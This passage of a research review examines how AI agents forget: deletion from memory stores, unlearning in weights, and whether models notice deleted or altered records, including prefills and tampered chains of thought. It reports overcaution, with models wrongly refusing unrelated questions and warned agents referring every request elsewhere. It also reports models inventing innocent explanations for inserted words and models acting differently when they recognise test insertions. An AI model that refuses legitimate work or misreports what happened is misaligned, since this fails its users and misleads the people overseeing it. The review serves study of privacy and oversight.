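The address may be in the model's weights, the raw chat log, a summary, a user profile, or the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software search text by meaning. It may also be on a web page that the agent can find again. Xu and colleagues call it "split forgetting" when a deletion works in one place but another still reveals the fact. In their example, an old address passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a cached response. A backup can also restore the address later, and if the agent has already emailed it to someone, no change to the agent will undo that.

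Some memory systems don't even delete the original record. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the usual approach to forgetting is decay, in which software lowers the rank of memories that the agent seldom uses. The right query will still retrieve them.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's summaries can reveal after the raw records are deleted. They planted random codes in 50 chat histories, deleted them from the raw records, and tried to get the agent to repeat them. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, deletion reduced the recovery rate from 79% to zero when the agent kept only raw records. When it also kept summaries of key facts, the summaries revealed codes 21% of the time, whether or not the raw records were deleted. The figure for GPT-4o-mini after deletion was 22%.

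These rates probably understate the problem for real requests. Summaries tend to leave out details such as random codes, and most of the codes were already missing from them before anything was deleted. A summary of key facts is much more likely to keep a diagnosis or an address.

Accounts of this audit differ on whether rewriting the summaries from the cleaned records removes every code. Chen and colleagues report that no codes survived rewriting, and that none survived when the software removed the codes from every store or replaced them with a redaction mark. Xu and colleagues, in a September 2026 survey, give recovery rates of 11% and 10% after rewriting and zero for the other two methods. They may have used a different version of the paper. Zero is more plausible, because a model can't reproduce a random code from text that no longer contains it, but a developer who relies on rewriting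 should check the new summaries.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret with matched agents that never had. After the researchers deleted the original record, one direct question recovered the secret from the exposed agents in about two thirds of cases, and never from the others. Some recovery was to be expected, because the summaries in this test copied the records word for word. In a more informative experiment, the secret was a three-part code that was never in memory as a whole. Its parts were in separate records, and the rule for joining them was public. Three small models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

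Recovery fell to zero when the software removed every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt those that also had other sources. This worked because the test came with a complete list of which summaries drew on which records. Agents that have to record such links themselves often miss some.

### Asking an agent to forget

These researchers deleted records directly. Users often just tell an agent to forget something, and its software then has to work out what to remove. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built a benchmark called BEMULA to test this. It has 50 invented users, each with a long series of chats, and 135 requests of six kinds:

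| What the user wants forgotten | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | a physical examination in December 2024 |
| Several facts | a plan to study critical care nursing, and a favourite cycling trail |
| A whole category | all financial information |
| An inference | how long the user has lived in their current home |
| A period of time | everything from around June 2024 |
| A fact with a replacement | a taste for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants, which is now for Italian ones |

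Each dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the request, because an agent that never stored a fact would otherwise seem to have forgotten it. Except for replacements, an agent gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can state that fact in the control version. For a request to pass, the agent must also still know three unrelated facts, be able to learn a new fact of the same type, and resist five attempts to extract the old one.

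Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with up to three language models each, along with models that simply had the full chat history in their context. The table shows the percentage scores with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

| System | Stored the fact | Forgot it on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat history | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 |
| Naive RAG | 75.9 | 14.7 | 67.3 | 12.9 |
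| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 |
| LightMem | 92.9 | 17.9 | 88.0 | 18.0 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 | 16.1 | 82.7 | 18.7 |

None of these systems passed any of the requests. The best result with any model came from LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which passed two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

The pass rate is a harsh measure. A typical request comes with about 15 questions, so a system that got 90% of them right, with errors falling at random, would pass only about a fifth of requests. In the extraction scores, an agent gets credit for resisting an attempt only if the same attempt succeeded in the control version, so an attempt that fails in both versions counts against the agent. A score of 27.6% therefore doesn't mean that the other 72.4% of attempts revealed the fact. But the scores for simply forgetting the fact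 are low too. The highest was 53.6%, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the full history.

### Why the requests fail

In most of the memory systems, a request to forget something leaves the stored information unchanged. Naive RAG saves every message and has no way to delete one, so it stores "please forget my address" alongside the address. LightMem updates and merges its entries offline, too late to act on a request during the chat. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. Mem0 can delete entries but rarely did, and when it failed with GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent usually repeated the unwanted fact word for word. A-MEM can't delete a note but can rewrite one when a related message arrives, which may explain why it did better than those four.

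LangMem was the only system with a working deletion step during the chat, and Xie and colleagues had to switch it on. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it removed facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address, and could then answer only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts. It had also stored only half of the target facts in the control version, which limited how much credit it could get for forgetting. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it kept 74% of the unrelated facts and forgot 40.6% of the targets. LangMem can remove only notes that its search finds, and it did worse in longer dialogues. With GPT-5.6-Luna, its forgetting score fell from 66.7% in the shortest fifth of the dialogues to 21.9% in the longest.

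A model with the full history can't delete anything, so it can only follow the instruction not to use the fact. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash applied the instruction too broadly. It got 81 of the 150 questions about unrelated facts wrong, 66 of them with a blanket reply that it didn't have the information.

Requests to forget a category or a period were the hardest, since they require an agent to find every relevant entry and no others. Replacements looked easier, judging by how often systems gave the new value. With the two stronger models, every system did so at least 61.9% of the time, but none scored above 30.5% for resisting extraction of the old value, so most of these systems were reporting the new value without having removed the old one.

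Xie and colleagues never called a system's delete function, so their results don't apply to a delete button on a settings page. Their dialogues are synthetic and leave out agents that use tools, which can copy a fact into files and outside services.

### Facts that other records imply

When a user asks an agent to forget an inference, there may be no entry to delete. In BEMULA's example, the user has mentioned where they live and when they moved in, but never how long they have lived there. An agent that keeps both facts can still work out the answer, as with the Weasley siblings. To comply, it must either delete at least one fact that the user may want it to keep, or keep both and refuse to draw the conclusion. The second option is suppression. BEMULA accepts either. Only 13 of its requests are of this kind, too few to compare systems reliably.

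Deleting a stated fact can run into the same difficulty. For instance, a reader can infer the colour of a missing draw from the urn agent's note of a 0.7 credence, so erasing the draw means deleting or recalculating the note too.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested this with 456 secrets that they designed by hand and hid in months of simulated conversation. Each secret appears openly in at least one message, but ordinary records also imply it. For example, someone who learns from a contract which firm is involved can look up its owner in a company filing, then find the name of the owner's spouse in notes about a dinner. Let D be the messages that state the secret, and call a set of other messages sufficient if together they imply it and no smaller part of the set does. Deleting a set of messages X removes the secret if

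D ⊆ X, and X contains at least one message from every sufficient set

A secret has about 16 sufficient sets on average. Because these sets overlap, deleting three well-chosen messages besides D is usually enough, and deleting five is always enough.

Zhang and colleagues measured recovery by asking the agent about the secret through its normal search and by giving the same model all the surviving evidence directly. When they deleted only the messages that stated the secret, an agent that searched individual messages answered 57–60% of the questions, down from 91–95%. Given the evidence directly, models could still work out 85–99% of the secrets across all five memory designs. They then had a model choose ten more messages to delete from the twenty that the agent's search ranked highest. That was twice as many as any secret needed, yet 39–76% of the secrets were still recoverable.

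Deletion failed in large part because the search never found the evidence. Giving the model more candidates to choose from, while still deleting only ten, worked better than deleting all twenty of the original candidates. Secrets like the one about the spouse were especially hard to remove because the messages that imply them share little wording with the request. Secrets that depend on adding up several values were easier to remove because deleting any one value makes the calculation impossible.

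The second measure shows what someone could learn if they had the right records, so it overstates what a casual question would reveal. It is still the better test of deletion, because a different question or an improved search tool might later bring those records together.

### Unlearning the weights of a working agent

Lin and colleagues started from the other end, with models whose weights had already undergone unlearning. Their benchmark, AUBench (October 2026), uses the 200 fictional authors of TOFU. They applied three unlearning methods to two models with 8 billion parameters, with ten of the authors as the forget set, then gave the models a memory store, a search tool over saved web pages, or both. They scored each answer by the words it shares with a reference answer:

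F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The method that lowered the forget-set score most was the KL-regularised variant of gradient ascent on Qwen3-8B, which brought it down from 43.6% to 16.8%. In the full agent, however, the same model had the highest forget-set score of the three Qwen models:

| What the agent could use | Forget-set F1 | Retain-set F1 | Forget-set questions where it searched |
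|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 16.8% | 19.1% | – |
| Weights and memory | 30.1% | 48.8% | – |
| Weights and search | 14.9% | 18.7% | 60.5% |
| Weights, memory and search | 36.9% | 63.0% | 0.5% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed. But according to the caption of their first figure, neither the memory nor the web pages ever contained the target facts. If so, the memory couldn't have supplied them.

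The evidence elsewhere in the paper is mixed. The saved web pages cover all 200 authors and 4,000 facts. The researchers built these pages from the same profiles as the memory, which suggests that the forget-set authors were in both. In one example, a model with memory correctly mentions that a forget-set author's mother was a zoologist, a fact it left out when using only its weights.

The scores fit the caption better. Averaged over the three methods, memory raised the retain-set score by 18 points on Llama and 26 on Qwen, but it raised the forget-set score by only 1 and 7. If the store had covered both groups of authors equally well, we would expect the two gains to be closer, unless unlearning had also made the models worse at using retrieved text about the forget-set authors.

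The last row of the table suggests another explanation for part of the rise. With both memory and search, the Qwen model searched on only one of the 200 forget-set questions, yet it scored almost 7 points higher than with memory alone. On the retain set it searched even less often and gained 14 points. Search results can't explain these gains, but describing the tool in the prompt may have changed how the model wrote its answers, which would affect a score that counts shared words.

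So the rise from 16.8% to 36.9% isn't good evidence that memory brought back deleted facts. If the memory store held those facts, the rise shows only that an undeleted copy was still usable. Otherwise, the rise must have come from something else, such as the style of the answers or traces left in the weights. The evaluation software saved the records it retrieved for each question, so the researchers could check whether any were about the ten authors. A stronger test would compare agents with and without those authors' records, and include a model that had never been trained on those authors.

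Falls in the score are also hard to interpret, because a lower forget-set score doesn't necessarily mean better forgetting. Adding search alone lowered the average forget-set score from 29.7% to 12.9%, but it also lowered the retain-set score from 34.9% to 17.3%. The Qwen models often gave no answer, and in one case a model asked about one author described another's childhood.

### Backflow between weights and memory

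An agent can also recover information that was deleted from only its weights or only its memory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this loop between weights and memory "backflow" in *Agentic Unlearning*. If a company removes a patient's diagnosis from the weights but leaves it in memory, the agent retrieves it and uses it again. If the company clears only the memory, the model may produce the diagnosis from its weights, and the agent may then save it as a new memory.

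Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, treats the memory first so that the deleted material isn't retrieved while the weights are changing:

1. The software adds the target memories to a blocklist, which stops the agent from retrieving them.
2. It follows links from those memories to the summaries and other items drawn from them. It removes items with no other source and keeps those that retained memories also support.
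3. It deletes the target memories and their embeddings.
4. It trains the model on the forget set and the retain set together.

Keeping a shared summary in step 2 is safe only if the software also updates it, because the summary may still contain the deleted fact. Rebuilding such summaries from the remaining records, as in AfterDeleteBench, avoids this problem.

The training in step 4 minimises

ordinary loss on the retain set + λT² × KL(model ‖ random model) on the forget set

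The random model is a network with untrained weights, whose predictions are spread widely over possible tokens. The coefficient λ sets the weight of forgetting, and the temperature T flattens both sets of predictions when it is above 1. Unlike gradient ascent, this method sets a definite target for the model's uncertainty, but the target is higher than a Bayesian would want, since some answers are more likely than others even without the deleted data.

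Wang and colleagues tested the method on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. When they used it to remove 100 MedQA exam questions, the model's accuracy on those questions fell from 89.3% to 73.0%, while its accuracy on unseen test questions rose from 91.0% to 92.5%. The score for how well an outsider could tell from the model's errors which questions it had trained on fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the memory store, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78% to 14%, and accuracy on the retain set rose from 54% to 56%.

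A model with good medical knowledge can answer many exam questions it has never seen, so an accuracy of 73% doesn't show that the deletion failed. It needs to be compared with the accuracy of an agent without the data. The nearest comparison uses another exam set, MedMCQA, for which the researchers rebuilt the memory from the retained data alone. The agent with the rebuilt memory got 72.0% of the forget-set questions right, and the agent treated with their method got 71.3%. However, the agent with the rebuilt memory still had its original weights, so the comparison doesn't show how a fully retrained agent would score.

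Treating both stores worked better than treating either one, but on MedQA the weights accounted for nearly all of the drop in accuracy:

| Treatment | Accuracy on the forget set | Outsider's score |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 85.7% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 0.552 |

These results don't directly show that the method prevents backflow. In a short test of a working agent, retrieval of a deleted item fell from 100% to zero. But as Xu and colleagues note, the reported sequence doesn't establish that anyone checked again after the agent's memory or weights changed further. A test of backflow would have to let the agent keep working and saving notes, then look for the deleted fact.

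Blocking such notes requires a record of what the agent is supposed to forget, and that record could reveal the secret. Saleh and colleagues avoid this by storing a keyed fingerprint, a short code computed from the secret with a key that the agent can't access. Before the agent saves a recovered value, the software computes that value's fingerprint and blocks the save if it matches the stored one. The filter recognises only the exact text, so a version with different capital letters or an extra space would get past it. It also can't stop the agent from telling someone the secret without saving it.

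## Whether an agent notices that its record was changed

An agent that knows someone deleted part of its record may be able to learn from the deletion itself. When the urn agent lost the record of its second draw, the remaining red and black draws cancelled out, leaving its credence in urn A at 0.5. That figure is based on the assumption that the deletion was unrelated to the ball's colour.

### What a gap can reveal

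Suppose the record shows a gap where the second draw was, and the agent knows that the editor deletes this draw only if it is red. The agent can infer from the gap that the ball was red, so its credence in urn A should be 0.7, as if it could still see the entry. If the editor ignores colour, the gap is no evidence about the ball and the credence stays at 0.5. For policies in between, let d_red and d_black be the chances that the editor deletes a red ball and a black one. With the other two draws cancelling, the odds in favour of urn A are

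(0.7 × d_red + 0.3 × d_black) / (0.3 × d_red + 0.7 × d_black)

An agent that can't see the gap can't use either fact. It finds a record of two draws and settles on 0.5 under either policy. If it suspects a deletion, it can only weigh that possibility against the possibility that nothing was deleted. Suppose it knows that the editor removes every red ball from the middle of the record, and it thinks a middle draw was as likely as not. Its credence in urn A should then be 0.57, because the editor would have left a black ball in place, so any deleted ball must have been red.

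The same reasoning solves the Monty Hall puzzle, an example in Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities*. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens the third door and reveals a goat. If the contestant conditionalises only on the fact that the car isn't behind the third door, she gives the other two a credence of 1/2 each. But the host had to open the third door if the car was behind the second, whereas he could have opened either the second or the third if it was behind the first. If he chooses at random in that case, her credence in the second door should be 2/3.

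Conditionalising on the content of a message alone is correct only if the message was equally likely in every possibility that fits it. For the urn agent, a gap must be equally likely whether the ball was red or black. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition holds rather rarely. People often don't know how the information they receive was selected, and *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for such cases. An urn agent that knows nothing about the editor's policy can be sure only that the right credence lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

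### Spotting an omission

Language models find additions much more easily than omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked them to list the missing lines. The best model scored 71% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. When the researchers instead added foreign lines to poems, the three models they tested found nearly all the added lines. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism can't easily detect a gap because it has no token to attend to. Putting a placeholder in each gap improved scores by 35.7% on average.

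These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But they had the original document for comparison, which an agent with an edited memory usually lacks. Semenov and Dorofeev argue that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI systems that check clinical notes, adds that a checker can't insert placeholders unless it already has the locations of the gaps. The software that makes a deletion has this information, and some products already leave a placeholder when they clear a tool result.

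Models can also treat a partial record as complete when the text suggests otherwise. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) gave three models lists of items and asked questions such as whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. None of the listed titles did. The right answer is "no" if the list is the conference's official index, but "unknown" if it is the top 20 results of a search. With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where they should have answered "unknown". When only the type of source implied that a list was partial, they were right at most 28% of the time under any of the four main prompts. An agent that reasons this way would conclude that a guest has no nut allergy because its notes don't mention one.

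Models also have trouble noticing changes to their own reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered half of the reasoning traces of four open-weight models and asked the models whether anyone had changed them. Even when warned that their reasoning might have been changed, the models generally did modestly better than guessing, and they did no better without the warning. When the researchers deleted the second half of a trace, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly above chance. The models rarely identified where a single step was missing, even when told that one was. They were about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning, which suggests that they relied on oddities in the text rather than memory of what they had written.

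During a long task, an agent may need to notice without being prompted that its context has degraded. *CTXAgent* (2026) cites an experiment in which open-weight models with a tool for compacting their context failed to do this. The researchers who ran the experiment thought leading commercial models might need less help.

### Altered replies

A prefill is text that someone else puts in a model's turn as though the model had written it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the same 198 conversations, sometimes with one of the assistant's replies replaced by text from another source. Each model rated how likely it was that the reply came from a different source than the others. The score is the chance that a model gives a random replaced reply a higher rating than a random original, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored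 highest, at 0.80, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored between 0.34 and 0.43, which means they tended to rate the originals higher.

The researchers then asked the same models to continue the conversations, with no hint that anything might be wrong. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations, even those that could often identify a replaced reply when asked.

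The conversations came from public collections, so the tested models hadn't written the original replies either. The test measured whether a model could tell that one reply didn't match the rest. A second experiment used replies that contradicted a model's own opinions. Wang and colleagues collected harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those it answered the same way seven times. They then inserted text in favor of the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was placed, and never denied writing text that was its own. It did much better when it could reason before answering.

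Models often returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion, and sometimes identified it but went along with it anyway. Across models, the ability to identify the insertion was almost unrelated to the ability to return to the usual preference (r = 0.08). Returning to a stable preference is also easier than recovering lost evidence, because a model can work out again which games it prefers but has no usual answer to return to if someone changes an account number in its notes.

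### Words changed in mid-answer

A similar gap between registering a change and reporting it appeared when the tampering was more obvious. In the *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open-weight models answer simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Three of the 19 models then judged all the replies.

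Every model became less certain of its next words after a swap. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each word it wrote, rose by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. The share of replies that remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46%. For example, one model, asked how many days there are in a week, apologised for having written "Rowboat". Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been switched. The model with the largest rise in surprisal remarked on the odd word only 13% of the time. When models tried to explain the odd word, they usually invented an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

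The swaps also made most of the replies incoherent, so many models may have been unable to explain anything. The software changed their explanations too, so a model couldn't write "the" even to report that it was missing. Cetoli didn't test any leading commercial models.

### Why yes-or-no questions mislead

Cetoli looked at unprompted reactions because models tend to say yes when asked whether they have detected something. A model that always said yes would catch every edit, so its answers mean little unless it is also asked about unaltered text. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an assistant had behaved badly. The researchers had no transcripts of Claude itself behaving badly for comparison, so the model may have been rejecting the behaviour instead of recognising that someone else wrote the text.

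A comparison was available for coding transcripts, and there Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all of them, including most of its own successful work. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to say they had written a transcript if the work in it had succeeded. Some models also responded to stray formatting left by the test software. Answers based on such cues can be right even if the model doesn't remember what it wrote.

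Asking an agent about tampering can also make it suspect tampering. Claude Opus 4.5 detected fewer insertions when Wang and colleagues asked only whether it had written every word itself than when their question described the possibility of tampering. A high score on a direct question therefore doesn't show that an agent would notice the same edit during ordinary work.

### Comparing a reply with an earlier intention

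A model could also detect an altered reply by comparing it with what it had been about to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence, asked for a word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the activation pattern for "bread" to a model's internal activity as it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intended, sometimes inventing a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect, so the models' answers appear to have depended on activity from before the reply. The models were like a traveller to Shangri-La after the guardians had replaced both her memories and her credence. Lindsey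 stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable. In another test, the two models noticed and named an added pattern at best only about 20% of the time.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar comparison in an open-weight Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For example, the researchers asked it to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". The model could report that someone else had written the opening. When they replaced its stored computations for the question with those for a question about haggis, it mostly stopped reporting this. Doing the reverse made it disown answers it had chosen freely. The model also made more confident predictions when reading its own text than when reading other models' text, but it didn't use that signal in its reports. This may help explain why so many of Cetoli's models registered a swap without mentioning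 it.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's test of whether models notice added patterns and broadly reproduced the result in Qwen and Llama models. Under one of these interventions, however, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported added patterns more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

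Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in this condition too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, not that someone has interfered with them. An agent with only that ability would also suspect tampering when a genuine record was surprising.

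Even if this comparison were reliable, it would be of limited use for edited memory, because it relies on the internal activity produced when the agent read the question that led to the reply. If compaction has removed that question, or if the agent reads an altered note in a new session, there is presumably no earlier intention left to check.

### How far to trust an intact record

An agent that knows edits are possible must decide how much to rely on a record that looks complete. Suppose the only possible edits are deletions that leave a visible gap, and the editor chooses which draws to delete only by the ball's colour. The agent can then give the remaining draws full weight, because the editor was as likely to keep a red ball from urn A as one from urn B.

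Replacement does call for a discount. Let e be the chance that someone overwrote an entry with a colour picked at random. A red entry should then multiply the odds in favour of urn A by

(0.7 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × e) / (0.3 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × e)

If e is 0.1, the record of red, red and black supports a credence of 0.68 instead of 0.7, so a small risk of random errors hardly changes the result. If e is 0.5, the same record supports only 0.6. An agent that assumed e was 0.5 when its record was accurate would need eight more reds than blacks to reach a credence of 0.95, instead of four.

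The possibility that someone forged the entire record weakens the evidence more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a forger wrote ten reds regardless of what the agent drew. A record of ten reds would normally support a credence above 0.999 in urn A, but with this possibility it supports only 0.79. Ten reds are unusual even for urn A, so forgery becomes a serious rival explanation. An agent should therefore ask what particular edits someone could have made and why, because a vague suspicion doesn't determine how much to discount the record. Checking the record against an independent source would also help more than rereading it.

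An agent that distrusted all its memory would have little to reason from. It would even need memory for evidence of how reliable its memory has been, as Weatherson argued about people. In practice, a warning not to trust their memory made Kwon's agents refer every request elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a milder warning that someone might have inserted text in its turns. The warning raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and made the model more likely to reject the inserted positions. But in one condition, the share of untouched conversations in which the model moved away from its own earlier answer rose from 1% to 12%. At the 12% rate, if 1% of conversations had been altered and the model reversed its answer in all of them, more than 90% of its reversals would still be mistakes.

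### Telling the agent about edits

A notice attached to a particular deletion avoids some of this cost because it directs suspicion to one place. It also makes the rest of the record more trustworthy. If someone alters one entry in ten and marks 95% of the changes, the chance that an unmarked entry has been altered is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.006

Without any marks, it would be 0.1. Marking helps only if the agent has good reason to believe that editors mark their changes, and it doesn't help against intruders, who have no reason to mark theirs.

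The notice should also explain why the item was removed. The agent should revise conclusions based on a draw that was misread, but it can keep conclusions based on a draw that the software removed to save space. None of these experiments told an agent about a specific deletion and then checked how it revised its beliefs. However, the gains from placeholders in AbsenceBench suggest that models would at least notice the deletion.

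The best argument for not telling an agent about a deletion comes from requests to erase personal data. If the urn agent can see a gap and knows that the editor deletes only red balls, its credence should be 0.7, as if it had seen the deleted ball, rather than the leave-data-out posterior of 0.5. The agent has responded correctly to its evidence, but the deletion has failed to remove the ball's influence. A notice that a patient has removed a psychiatric diagnosis would similarly reveal much of what she wanted the agent to forget. A neutral notice reveals less, but if people mostly delete things that embarrass them, it is still some evidence of an embarrassing fact.

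Researchers also have a reason not to announce edits during tests. They insert replies to see how a model would behave in situations that rarely arise naturally, and a model that recognises the insertion may behave differently. That reason doesn't apply to ordinary use, where an agent acts on its record and its mistakes affect people.

Telling the agent seems better for corrections and for deletions made to save space, since the content isn't secret and the agent may need to revise its conclusions. For erasure requests, the software could remove the data and everything derived from them without telling the agent, and keep a protected log for the people responsible. The agent then couldn't learn from the gap, which is what the person who made the request wanted.
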